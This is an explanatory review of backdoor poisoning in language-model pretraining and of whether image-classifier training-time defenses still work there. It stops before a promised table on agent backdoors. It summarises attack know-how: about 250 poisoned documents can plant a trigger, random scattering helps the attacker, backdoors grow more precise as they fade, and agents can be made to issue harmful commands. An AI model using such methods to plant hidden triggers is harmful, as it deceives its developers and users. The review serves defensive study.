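# Whether training-time backdoor defenses can work for single-epoch foundation-model pretraining

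## What is a pretraining backdoor, and what counts as a training-time defense?

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one by adding doctored examples to the training data, which is called poisoning. Researchers have published defenses since 2018, mostly for small image classifiers. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on the subject and found that over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. Large language models have made the problem more pressing because developers train them on public web text. The AI company Anthropic points out that this text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can write some of it.

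Some defenses change the training procedure so that partly poisoned data still yields a clean model. Many of these rely on how a model's errors on each labeled example change over repeated passes through the data. In pretraining, a language model is trained on most documents only once, and the documents have no labels. How many of the older defenses still work under these conditions depends on some details of pretraining.

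### Pretraining, step by step

A foundation model is a large model that developers first train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. For a language model the first stage, pretraining, consists of one exercise repeated trillions of times: given the text so far, predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss measures how badly the prediction turned out. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, write the loss of a model with parameters θ on a document x as

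$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{j=1}^{|x|} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

which is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a predicted probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum; one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. The text supplies both the question and the answer, so nobody has to label anything.

Training proceeds in gradient steps. In each step, the computer takes a batch of text, calculates the loss, uses the gradient to find which direction to change each parameter to lower that loss, and moves the parameters slightly in that direction. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a fairly small model, with 1.6 billion parameters, that was trained for 80,957 steps on 400 billion tokens. For most of the run, each batch held 1,152 windows of 4,096 tokens. Documents in its data average 1,356 tokens, so a batch mixed text from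 roughly 3,500 documents (calculated from the published figures). Loss on held-out text fell from 6.59 to 2.58, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct token rose from about 0.1% to about 8% (also calculated).

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. The *OPEN-1B* run ended after 0.89 of an epoch and used no document twice.

### The backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied a harmless backdoor in which a model writes English as usual but switches to German after a certain code word. The code word is the trigger and the switch is the behavior. To plant the backdoor, the researchers took an open 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its pretraining and resumed training on a mixture of clean text and poisoned documents.

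They then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of outputs that switch to German when the trigger is present. They also measured the share of outputs that stay in English in two other cases: when the trigger is absent (clean accuracy) and when the input contains a different string resembling the trigger (near-trigger accuracy). An attacker wants all three to be high. High clean and near-trigger accuracy make a backdoor hard to find, because a tester who never tries the exact trigger sees a model that behaves normally. The US standards agency NIST (2025) contrasts this with availability poisoning, which degrades a model's overall performance and therefore usually shows up in standard metrics.

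The language switch is useful to researchers because they can measure it directly on a pretrained model. According to Anthropic, many backdoors that are more worrying, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning. Most of the pretraining evidence therefore concerns low-stakes behaviors. For example, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger.

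### What the attacker and the defender can do

The attacker in this setting can only place some documents where a web crawler will collect them, for example by editing web pages. NIST's taxonomy of poisoning includes stronger capabilities, such as control over labels, source code or the model itself. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, separates attackers who manipulate only data from those who also run the training, and the attacker here belongs to the first group.

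The attacker also can't control the order of the data. In the *OPEN-1B* run, random number generators pick which source supplies the next document and shuffle the documents within each source, so poisoned documents would be scattered through training. If an attacker had planted 250 of them, they would have landed in about 250 of the 80,957 steps, nearly always one at a time among thousands of clean documents. This estimate is calculated from the published batch sizes, not measured in an experiment.

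Web text gives an attacker more control over labels than an image dataset does. An image classifier learns from pairs of image and label, and often someone other than the attacker assigns the label. The literature therefore distinguishes dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the label, from clean-label attacks, in which the label stays correct. This distinction mostly disappears with next-token prediction, because whoever writes a document also writes the correct answer to every prediction in it, so a defender can't look for labels that disagree with their inputs.

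The defender controls the training code and has all the data, but doesn't know the trigger, the behavior it causes, or the number of poisoned documents, which may be zero. These assumptions are stricter than those in much of the literature. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which covers generative language models, assumes the defender doesn't know the trigger but does know what the attack is meant to do, such as making the model comply with harmful requests. Abad and colleagues describe a trusted set of clean examples as a standard assumption. A pretraining team could assemble such a set, but a few thousand vetted documents would cover very little of what a web crawl contains.

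### Before, during and after training

Defenders can intervene at three points. Before training, they can filter the data to remove poisoned documents. During training, they can change the training procedure, which is what training-time defense means. After training, they can test the model for backdoors, try to remove them, or screen its inputs for triggers.

Papers on image classifiers use "pre-training defense" to mean any defense applied before training starts, which is unrelated to the pretraining of a language model. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of defenses work after training and 33% during it. Filtering data before training is rare in that literature, although every language model developer filters data heavily for quality.

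*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides training-time defenses into those that select reliable examples and those that reduce the effect of poisoned ones during optimization. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a widely copied method from 2021, combines the two. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) summarizes it as isolating examples with suspiciously low loss in the early epochs and later making the model unlearn them. A defense can also limit how much any single example can change the model, which doesn't require identifying the poisoned examples.

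Some methods fall near the line between data filtering and training-time defense. If a developer trains a small proxy model to score every document and removes the suspicious ones before the main run, that is filtering, even though the scores come from training a model. Weighting documents by source changes how much each one counts in training, but the weights depend on records about the source rather than on the model's behavior. The main training run is an attractive place to look for poisoned documents because every document already passes through the model, so getting one loss value per document takes almost no extra computation.

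A defense succeeds if it lowers the attack success rate, preserves most of the model's capability, and requires a practical amount of time, memory and computation. Researchers can test the attack success rate only on backdoors they planted themselves, so a good result covers only the kinds of attack they thought of. To measure capability, image researchers report accuracy on clean pictures; the equivalent for a language model is loss on held-out text plus benchmark scores. Computational requirements get the least attention. Abad and colleagues found that papers almost never report execution time, memory or computation. This omission hardly matters for a small classifier, but it matters a great deal for a model like the 32-billion-parameter one that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*. Pretraining and related stages for that model occupied up to 1,024 high-end processors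 for about 47 days, and a defense that requires a second full run would need that much computation again.

### One pass or several?

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 labeled training images in ten classes, and a typical classifier trains on them for dozens of epochs. Every image yields dozens of loss values, and its label places it in a group of 5,000 supposedly similar images, where an odd one may stand out. The data for *OPEN-1B* contains 332 million documents, which have no class labels and yield at most one loss value each.

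Zuo and colleagues write that most language models were trained for a single epoch before 2024, but that developers have since shifted toward reusing data. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) goes further and says that high-quality public text has run out, forcing developers to train for multiple epochs. Published recipes support a narrower claim, that developers repeat their best data several times but train on most web text once or not at all.

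Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how this works. The team started from a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens and built a mix of 5.9 trillion, which looks like less than one epoch. But within each of 24 topics the developers ranked web pages by quality, dropped the worst and repeated the best, up to seven times. In one example that Ettinger and colleagues give, the bottom 40% of pages disappear while the top 5% appear seven times each. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), on a model called Soofi S, sets an explicit epoch count for each source, with zero for medium-quality web text. Its first phase turns about 16.35 trillion distinct tokens into a pool of 23.05 trillion. (The run used only about 20 trillion of these, so the true repetition was a little lower than planned.)

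Other developers repeat data for different reasons. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) justifies several passes over a good corpus by arguing that they can beat one pass over a larger, worse one. *K2-V2* (2025) treats the number of copies of a page on the web as a rough sign of quality and repeats much-copied pages more often. This matters for defense because an attacker could post copies of a poisoned page to have it repeated more. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which uses openly licensed text, repeats its smaller sources on the assumption that they are good. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) instead describes broadening the web data after the team found excessive repetition in its most valuable subsets.

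| Recipe | Passes over the data |
|---|---|
| *OPEN-1B* | All sources 0.89 |
| Ettinger and colleagues | Web text 0.55 on average, best pages up to 7; arXiv papers 2.4; code 3.0; math web pages 4.5 |
| *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* | First phase, as planned: human-written code 3; math from the web 4; specialized synthetic text 5; scarce German web text 8.4 |
| *Loop the Loopies!* | First stage: 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text 4 |
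| *K2-V2* | Web pages that exist in several copies 3 to 10 |
| *The Common Pile v0.1* | Small sources 6 |
| *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* | Whole pool about 1.1 on average, or more |

The averages for Olmo 3 and Laguna are divisions of published token counts; the developers state the other figures themselves.

Research on data-constrained training suggests that these numbers could rise somewhat. A 2023 rule of thumb held that training on the same data for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as using fresh data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with runs on fresh text and found that a token in its second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. They also estimated that repeated tokens fall, on average, to half the value of fresh ones at roughly 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D is the number of training tokens and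 N the number of parameters. That gives about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Their formula comes from models of at most 361 million parameters, so applying it to large ones is a guess. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, found in more than 2,000 training runs that a scarce corpus tolerates 15 to 20 repetitions if it is mixed with plenty of fresh web text.

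For a defender, the average number of passes over the training data matters less than the number of passes over the part where a poisoned document would end up. The model trains once on an unremarkable web page, or never if a quality filter removes it. It may train three to eight times on a page that passes for good code, mathematics or excellent prose. The extra passes give the defender more loss values to compare, but also give the attacker more chances to teach the model the backdoor.

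## How do training-time defenses for image classifiers find poisoned examples?

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, argue that training-time defenses for image classifiers all do two jobs: they pick out the training examples that seem poisoned, and they handle those examples differently from the rest. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) picks out images that the model learns too quickly. Decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD) picks out images whose labels don't match their content. Gao and colleagues' own method, adaptively splitting defense (ASD), uses both ideas. (Activation clustering and spectral signatures, which are older, search the model's internal representations instead.)

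In most of these experiments, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and changes their labels to a single target class. BadNets adds a small patch, Blend mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. Without a defense, the trained classifier assigns nearly every triggered test image to the target class.

### Images that the model learns too fast

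ABL relies on the observation that models learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks, trained an ordinary classifier on each version, and plotted the average loss of clean and poisoned images separately. The poisoned loss fell much faster in all nine cases, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. A model can classify the poisoned images by learning only the trigger, whereas classifying clean images requires learning what varied cats and trucks look like. Li and colleagues consider this a weakness that attackers can't easily avoid, because a trigger that is hard to learn either makes a weak attack or needs more poison. In their data, the poisoned loss did fall faster for stronger attacks and higher poison rates.

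Li and colleagues give several reasons why the obvious defense, training for a few epochs and deleting the images with the lowest loss, fails. Poisoned images have low loss on average, but some still have high loss and would not be deleted. Those can be enough for a backdoor, because a few powerful attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have low loss too. When they trained normally on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with BadNets for 20 epochs and isolated the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 26% of those were poisoned.

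ABL therefore changes the loss function for the first 20 epochs. For an image x with label y and ordinary loss ℓ, it uses

$$\ell_{\text{LGA}}(x,y) = \operatorname{sign}\big(\ell(x,y)-\gamma\big)\cdot \ell(x,y), \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

where LGA stands for local gradient ascent. As long as an image's loss is above 0.5, training proceeds normally. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and the next training step pushes it back up. (A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the image's label a probability of about 61%, by calculation.) Clean images end up hovering around the threshold, while poisoned images sink past it because the model learns them so quickly. With this change, all of the isolated images in the BadNets test were poisoned, on CIFAR-10 and on two other datasets.

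After epoch 20, ABL sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10. It then trains normally on the whole dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy, and spends the last 20 epochs minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat{D}_c}\big[\ell(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in \hat{D}_b}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

where $\hat{D}_b$ is the isolated set and $\hat{D}_c$ is everything else. Because of the minus sign, training now raises the loss on the isolated images, and the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

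At a 10% poison rate, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images, so isolating 500 images leaves at least 4,500 poisoned ones in the supposedly clean set. When Li and colleagues deleted the 500 isolated images and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Unlearning the same 500 images reduced it to 3%, probably because all the poisoned images share one trigger and one target class, so breaking the link between trigger and class for a tenth of them breaks it for the others.

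Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%. Attack success varied from 3.0% for BadNets to 16.2% for Blend and 29.8% for an attack that combines features of ordinary images. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is harder to defend against because its trigger resembles patterns that occur naturally in clean images. On a dataset with no poison, ABL lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

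### Labels that don't fit the picture

ABL lets the model learn the backdoor and removes it later. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, tried to stop it from forming. They examined where poisoned images lie in a model's feature space, the internal representation in which images the model treats as similar are close together. After ordinary training with labels, the poisoned images formed a cluster of their own, whatever they depicted. After self-supervised training, which uses no labels, a poisoned picture of a dog lay among other pictures of dogs. Huang and colleagues conclude that the labels cause the clustering, because training on them rewards the model for treating all triggered images alike.

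DBD puts this into practice in three stages:

1. Remove all labels and train a feature extractor by self-supervision for 1,000 epochs. The model learns to produce similar features for differently altered copies of the same image. The alterations also tend to damage the trigger.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and train a simple classifier on top of it for 10 epochs, this time with all the images and their labels. Keep the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as trusted examples.
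3. Remove the labels from the other half and fine-tune the whole model by semi-supervised learning, which uses both images and labels from the trusted half but only images from the rest. On CIFAR-10 this takes 200 epochs.

In DBD's second stage, a low loss suggests that an image is clean, whereas in ABL it suggests that the image is poisoned. If a picture of a dog contains the trigger and is labeled "truck", DBD's features still describe a dog, so the classifier predicts "dog" and the loss is high. ABL's model has learned the trigger, so the same picture has a very low loss. Poisoned images can therefore have either the highest or the lowest losses, depending on whether the model has learned the trigger when the defense measures the loss.

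Huang and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poison rate. Attack success fell to 0.96% for BadNets, 1.73% for Blend and 0.39% for WaNet, while clean accuracy dropped two to three points to 91–92%. On a subset of ImageNet, which has larger images, attack success stayed below 0.4% with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Most of the protection comes from the self-supervised features. When the researchers replaced them with features from ordinary training and changed nothing else, attack success returned to 98–100%. A simple classifier on the self-supervised features, without the semi-supervised stage, had an attack success rate of 5–7% and a clean accuracy of only about 82%.

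DBD also kept the success rate of a clean-label attack at or below 0.34%, even though such an attack has no mismatched labels to detect. The defense presumably works because the trigger never becomes a useful feature.

The sorting is crude, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't aim for an accurate separation. If 5% of the images are poisoned and DBD removes the labels from half the dataset, at least 47% of the clean images lose their labels too. This false positive rate is tolerable for image classifiers because the model can still learn from an image without its label.

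### Sorting the data again at every epoch

ABL isolates suspected images only once, so any poisoned image it misses stays in the training set. ASD instead divides the training set again at every epoch into a clean pool and a polluted pool. The model trains on both pools throughout by semi-supervised learning, using the labels in the clean pool and ignoring those in the polluted pool. The rule for filling the clean pool changes twice during training.

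The clean pool starts with ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean. Until epoch 60, it grows every five epochs by the ten images in each class with the lowest loss, reaching only about 1,200 images on CIFAR-10 (calculated from these settings). The slow growth is deliberate. When Gao and colleagues enlarged the pool faster, many poisoned images got in and the defense failed, especially against WaNet and a clean-label attack. From epoch 60 to epoch 90, the clean pool consists of the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, regardless of class.

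By epoch 90 the images with high loss are a mixture. Some are poisoned, and others are clean but hard to classify, and their losses look much the same. Leaving out the hard ones hurts accuracy. Gao and colleagues separate them with what they call a meta-split. They make a temporary copy of the model, train the copy for one epoch on the entire dataset with all its labels, and calculate for each image how far the loss fell:

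$$\Delta(x,y) = \ell(x,y;\theta) - \ell(x,y;\theta')$$

Here θ is the real model's parameters and θ′ is the copy's. The copy learns the trigger almost immediately, so the losses of the poisoned images fall sharply and their Δ is large. A hard clean image is usually still hard after one more epoch, so its Δ is small. ASD takes the half of the dataset with the smallest Δ as the clean pool and discards the copy, so the real model never trains on the labels of the images ASD has flagged. ASD repeats this process until epoch 120.

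The meta-split relies on the same difference in learning speed as ABL, but it measures how much the loss changes after a fixed amount of training rather than the loss itself. In a test with 20% poisoned data, clean accuracy reached only about 80% without the meta-split.

Gao and colleagues compared the three methods under six attacks, mostly at a 5% poison rate. The table gives average clean accuracy, then average attack success, both in percent.

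| Dataset | No defense | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2 / 99.4 | 88.7 / 2.1 | 91.5 / 17.0 | 93.3 / 1.1 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 97.4 / 99.9 | 95.9 / 0.6 | 90.8 / 33.4 | 97.0 / 0.1 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 80.0 / 90.1 | 80.2 / 0.5 | 82.0 / 18.4 | 82.7 / 0.3 |
| VGGFace2 (faces), 30 classes | 91.4 / 99.3 | 91.3 / 50.3 | 90.6 / 0.8 | 91.4 / 0.5 |

DBD tends to stop an attack almost completely or not at all, which its averages don't show. On CIFAR-10 it held five attacks below a 1% success rate, but an attack with a different trigger for each image succeeded 100% of the time. Gao and colleagues attribute this failure to the second stage, in which DBD trains its classifier on every label, including the poisoned ones. They also measured a 100% success rate for Blend on their ImageNet subset, whereas Huang and colleagues had reported 0.16% for the same type of attack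 on theirs. Such a large disagreement suggests that a single published number for one of these defenses is weak evidence of how well it works.

ABL's reported results are better than a defender should expect in practice, because Gao and colleagues tried six values of the threshold γ for every attack and reported the best one. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so they couldn't choose γ this way. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that a threshold that is too small suppresses the backdoor poorly, while one that is too large interferes with learning from clean images. *BackdoorBench*, by contrast, found that ABL's settings made little difference against BadNets and Blend. Even with tuning, half of the attacks on face images still succeeded on average.

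ASD has the best results in the table, but it needs clean seed images. On CIFAR-10, it tolerated up to three poisoned images among the 100 seeds. With four, the Blend attack succeeded 99.9% of the time and the clean-label attack 98.9%. Using 100 clean ImageNet images as seeds worked nearly as well as using clean CIFAR-10 images, so the seeds don't have to come from the suspect dataset.

### When poison is rare or the trigger is easy to miss

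ABL's isolation step assumes that there are more poisoned images than it isolates. If only 50 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 are poisoned, then a set of 500 suspects must contain at least 450 clean ones, which the model would unlearn in the last part of training. A defender could isolate fewer images, but would have to guess how many. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, make this objection and add that the losses of clean and poisoned images can be too close together to separate. They propose measuring the model's confidence in its predictions and applying a fixed cutoff instead of a fixed percentage. Confidence also takes time to separate the two groups. After one epoch, the average confidence for clean images is far from the average for poisoned ones, but the model may still be less confident about some poisoned images than about most clean ones.

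Rare poison also weakens the signal that ABL depends on. *BackdoorBench* describes a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 in which all 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned at a 10% poison rate, but all 500 were clean at 5%, so ABL had no poisoned images to unlearn. Li and colleagues had reported that ABL completely stopped an attack of this type at a poison rate of 1%. The two experiments used different network architectures, and Li and colleagues turned off random cropping and similar alterations during the isolation stage, which may explain some of the difference.

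Cropping seems to matter for another exception too. *BackdoorBench* generally confirms that models learn poisoned images faster and rarely forget them. But in some BadNets runs, the training loss of the poisoned images was no lower than that of the clean ones, even though the finished model had a working backdoor. A defender who looked only at the loss would have seen nothing unusual. *BackdoorBench* suggests that random cropping sometimes cut off the small trigger. An image that has lost its trigger but kept its false label is hard to fit, so the average loss stays high while the model learns the backdoor from the images with intact triggers.

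Low poison rates don't hurt every defense. In *BackdoorBench*, which covers rates from 0.1% to 10%, attack success after DBD mostly rose with the poison rate. *BackdoorBench* attributes this to imperfect filtering, which misses more poisoned examples when there are more of them. A low poison rate can therefore make poisoned examples harder to find while making each miss less harmful.

Most published tests use poison rates of several percent. Li and colleagues tested ABL at rates as high as 50% and 70%. The lowest rate they report is 1%, where attack success after the defense ranged from zero to 13.4%. ASD kept the success rates of three attacks below 4% at a poison rate of 1%, and held a clean-label attack to about 3% or less at a poison rate of 0.6%, or 300 images. Newer work has mostly stayed in this range. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that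 ABL, ASD and three similar methods stop simple versions of two attacks at a poison rate of 5%. Tests of recent defenses below 1% are hard to find, and Abad and colleagues criticize the lack of a standard set of poison rates in the field. They also found most defenses fragile on ImageNet-1K, a dataset with a thousand classes, even at low poison rates.

Attacks, however, clearly work at poison rates below 1%. Li and colleagues found that four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 had nearly 100% success at a poison rate of 0.5% (250 images). In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) achieved an 87.8% success rate against an undefended model at a poison rate of 0.2% (100 images).

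### What the methods take for granted

All three methods visit the same examples many times. ABL trains for 20 epochs before isolating any examples. It worked about as well with 10, but Li and colleagues didn't report trying fewer. DBD goes through the data 1,010 times before it sorts, and ASD re-sorts for 120 epochs. During the meta-split, each round of sorting computes every image's loss before and after the trial update. Later methods also revisit the data repeatedly. According to *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), a recent defense called Harvey deliberately trains a backdoored reference model, then alternates between training it further on the suspected poison and splitting the dataset again.

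DBD and ASD also need a label that is separate from the input. They can withhold a suspicious image's label and still learn from the image, so they can tolerate wrongly flagging nearly half of the clean data. Web text has no separate label to withhold, so a defender who flagged half of a web crawl would have to discard that half or train on it anyway.

ABL also depends on the backdoor having a single target class. Wang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against attacks in which the same trigger leads to different wrong classes for different kinds of image. With one target class, ABL and five other defenses all brought attack success below about 12%. With several, none of the six worked reliably, and attack success exceeded 70% in half of the settings. They explain that ABL fails because the model now has to recognize what is in the picture as well as the trigger, so the backdoor is no longer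 easier to learn than the main task. Gao and colleagues tested an attack with as many targets as classes and found much lower attack success, at 2.7% for ABL, 0.2% for DBD and 3.6% for ASD. Their trigger was of another type and they had tuned ABL's threshold for the attack, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But the failure in Wang and colleagues' test is more worrying for a defender who can't tune the defense to the attack. A language model's backdoor needn't have a single target either, since its output can be any text that depends on the rest of the prompt.

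The assumption that poisoned examples are learned faster than clean ones can fail when the clean ones are also learned fast. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) applied ABL to a classifier built on an encoder already trained on other images. When ABL isolated 1% or 5% of the new training data, it picked out clean images instead of poisoned ones. A plausible explanation is that the encoder's existing features made many of the clean images easy, so their losses fell at least as quickly as those of the poisoned images. The nine loss curves behind ABL all came from networks that started with random parameters and so lacked such features.

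## How many poisoned documents does a pretraining attack need?

Most tests of backdoor defenses for image models poison several percent of the training data. For Olmo 3's 5.9-trillion-token mix, 1% would be 59 billion tokens, far more text than an attacker could easily place. But experiments since 2024 show that much smaller amounts can work, and that the amount needed for simple backdoors barely depends on the size of the corpus.

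### From a percentage to a count

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoning a language model during pretraining survive the later training that turns it into a chatbot. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens (100 million). They then applied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to favor the better of two answers.

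Three of Zhang and colleagues' four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, one made it repeat its prompt after a trigger, and one planted false or biased beliefs without any trigger. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect afterwards. They also lowered the poison rate of the gibberish attack by factors of ten, and it still worked at 0.001%, or about a million tokens.

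All these models trained on the same number of tokens, so a given poison rate always meant the same amount of poison. The results therefore can't show whether an attack's success depends on the rate or the amount. Developers train larger models on more data, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents for a larger model if success depends on the rate, but not if it depends on the amount.

Souly and colleagues separated the two. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computation efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations with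 three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish when they saw a trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, is low for fluent text and very high for random text. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size and dataset size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The threshold for this backdoor is therefore between 100 and 250 documents.

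The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the dataset for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the poisoning rate was more than 20 times lower for the larger one.

Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. This is at most part of the explanation, because the attack was also about equally effective when Souly and colleagues kept the model size fixed and varied the clean data by a factor of four. The clean text between poisoned documents seems to have erased little of what the model had learned from them. In the 13-billion-parameter runs with 250 poisoned documents, those documents were about a billion tokens apart on average, compared with 48 million in the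 standard runs of the smallest model (both calculated from the published totals).

The number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for backdoors, but not for every kind of poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text worsens a model's predictions on ordinary text. The damage followed a power law in the poison rate, so adding clean data reduces it. A plausible reason is that clean text constantly corrects general errors but rarely corrects a backdoor, because it almost never contains the trigger.

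The finding also covers only a limited range of dataset sizes and backdoors. The Olmo 3 mix is 23 times as large as the largest dataset in these experiments, and 250 documents would be about 0.000007% of the mix. Anthropic, which took part in the research, restricts the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

### Why poison works better when it is spread out

The experiments with the German-switching backdoor on Pythia, an open model, show which details of the data mixture matter. Each training step used a batch of 1,024 text sequences. Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch occurred (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

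Once a model had trained on a given number of poisoned sequences, the attack success rate was about the same however much clean data separated the poisoned batches. But the model needed more poisoned sequences in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Each batch produces only one step, however many poisoned sequences it contains, so putting the same sequences in fewer batches gives the model fewer of these steps.

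They offer this as a hypothesis and note that the effect appears only at densities a real attack would hardly reach. If the hypothesis is right, random shuffling helps the attacker because it puts nearly every poisoned document in a separate training step.

Another experiment varied how much clean text the model had seen before poisoning began. The researchers took Pythia from about a quarter, half and 99% of the way through pretraining and trained each version on batches of only poisoned sequences. All three used the same learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. The backdoor worked well in every case after four batches, or 4,096 sequences, so the model that had almost finished pretraining was no harder to poison than the one a quarter of the way through.

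The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can depend heavily on the learning rate, even if the size of the corpus hardly affects it. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through its public interface, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they cut the learning rate by a factor of 16.

Those fine-tuning experiments also support a near-constant count. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the backdoor passed 80% success somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The researchers fitted a formula in which the required count grows as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset, so slowly that it is almost constant. But the count also depends on what the model has to learn. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that taught a model to make a hidden tool call. Success again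 depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the dataset, but no backdoor formed with fewer than 750, and most successful runs used about 1,000 or more.

### How well backdoors survive further training

To test whether clean data eventually removes a backdoor, Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models until the language switch worked almost every time, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three such comparisons, the researchers did not draw a general rule.

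In a further run, they inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and finished the original schedule on clean data. The attack's success declined roughly logarithmically, so each further drop took longer than the one before. The model quickly stopped reacting to strings that resembled the trigger. A backdoor from early in training can therefore become more precise as it weakens, and a tester is then less likely to find it by chance. If an attacker's documents are scattered at random, some also appear near the end of the run, with little clean text after them.

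Post-training can weaken the backdoor more. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack's success rate dropped nearly to zero. For versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had acquired the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%. These results are encouraging, but the training directly opposed the planted behavior. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't target it so precisely, although ordinary safety training may still cover some behaviors, such as complying with harmful requests.

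Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a pretrained model, but they didn't put those models through realistic post-training. An attacker may need more documents for the backdoor to still work in a finished product.

### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced the effects of poisoned pretraining data through to a finished agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text for one epoch. They then post-trained the models on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command chosen by the attacker.

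They tried two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text already found on a particular target's computers, so it can turn up in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads. For each test prompt, they gave the agent 32 tries and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. The table shows the results after post-training for a poison rate of 0.1%. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the range in parentheses.

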